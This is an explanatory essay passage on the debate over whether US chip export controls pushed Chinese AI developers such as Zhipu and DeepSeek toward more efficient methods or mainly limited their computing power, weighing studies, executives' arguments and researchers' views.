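Zhipu's case is part of a wider dispute about export controls. Some researchers argue that a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, while others think it mainly slows them down.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence of a shift towards efficiency. It uses keywords to find AI preprints about saving compute, memory or other resources, and compares the quarterly counts from China and the United States. After the October 2022 controls, China's count rose relative to the US count in areas such as compression, more efficient fine-tuning and faster inference.

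Jin and colleagues present this as an association, not proof that the controls caused the change. They compare numbers of papers rather than shares, and Chinese AI research was growing rapidly, so China could have gained on the US in these topics without putting more emphasis on them. Many of the keywords, such as "distillation" and "adapter", also belong to fields that grew everywhere after the release of ChatGPT.

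Their second result concerns forks, the copies programmers make of public code repositories. Around the time of four US policy announcements between 2022 and 2024, weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in the US group. But Jin and colleagues assigned forks to countries by the hour of day they were made. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's normally are, the Chinese group also includes forks made during the European working day. The result is therefore weak evidence about Chinese programmers, and it measures interest in open models more than efficiency.

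DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that responded to scarcity with better engineering. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says the company reportedly used a few thousand H800s and rearranged the training work to make up for their slower connections. It adds that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress.

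Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the main reply that same month. He argued that DeepSeek-V3's low cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs. Developers usually spend such savings on better models, so a company with more chips gains more from the same discovery. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and Amodei favours strict controls, but his argument does not depend on these interests. Zhipu used its more efficient designs to build larger models, which supports part of his argument.

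Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in 2025 that the controls affect a country's total computing capacity more than the quality of its best model. A developer may have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run many experiments or serve millions of users. He also expected the effects to arrive late, because data centres keep using the chips they already have for years after a ban.

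Chinese developers have supplied some of the best evidence for this side. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in December 2025 that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because they had used less training compute. Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* cites three people with direct knowledge who linked Zhipu's growing shortage of computing power to surging demand and export controls. This is the most direct report that the controls were holding Zhipu back, but it dates from 2026 and does not concern the design of GLM-4.5.

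Critics of the controls answer that the remaining gap is small and that the restrictions give China a reason to build its own chip industry. They can point out that GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the scores Zhipu published, and that Zhipu now serves its models on Chinese chips. Supporters reply that American developers can adopt every efficiency method that Chinese developers publish and run it on more and better chips.

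Both sides could be partly right, because scarcity can make engineers use each chip more carefully and still leave them with less computing power. Measuring the net effect would require a group of Chinese developers with the same money and skills but unrestricted access to chips, and no such group exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "constraints breeding creativity" among the possible side effects of export controls that still need research.
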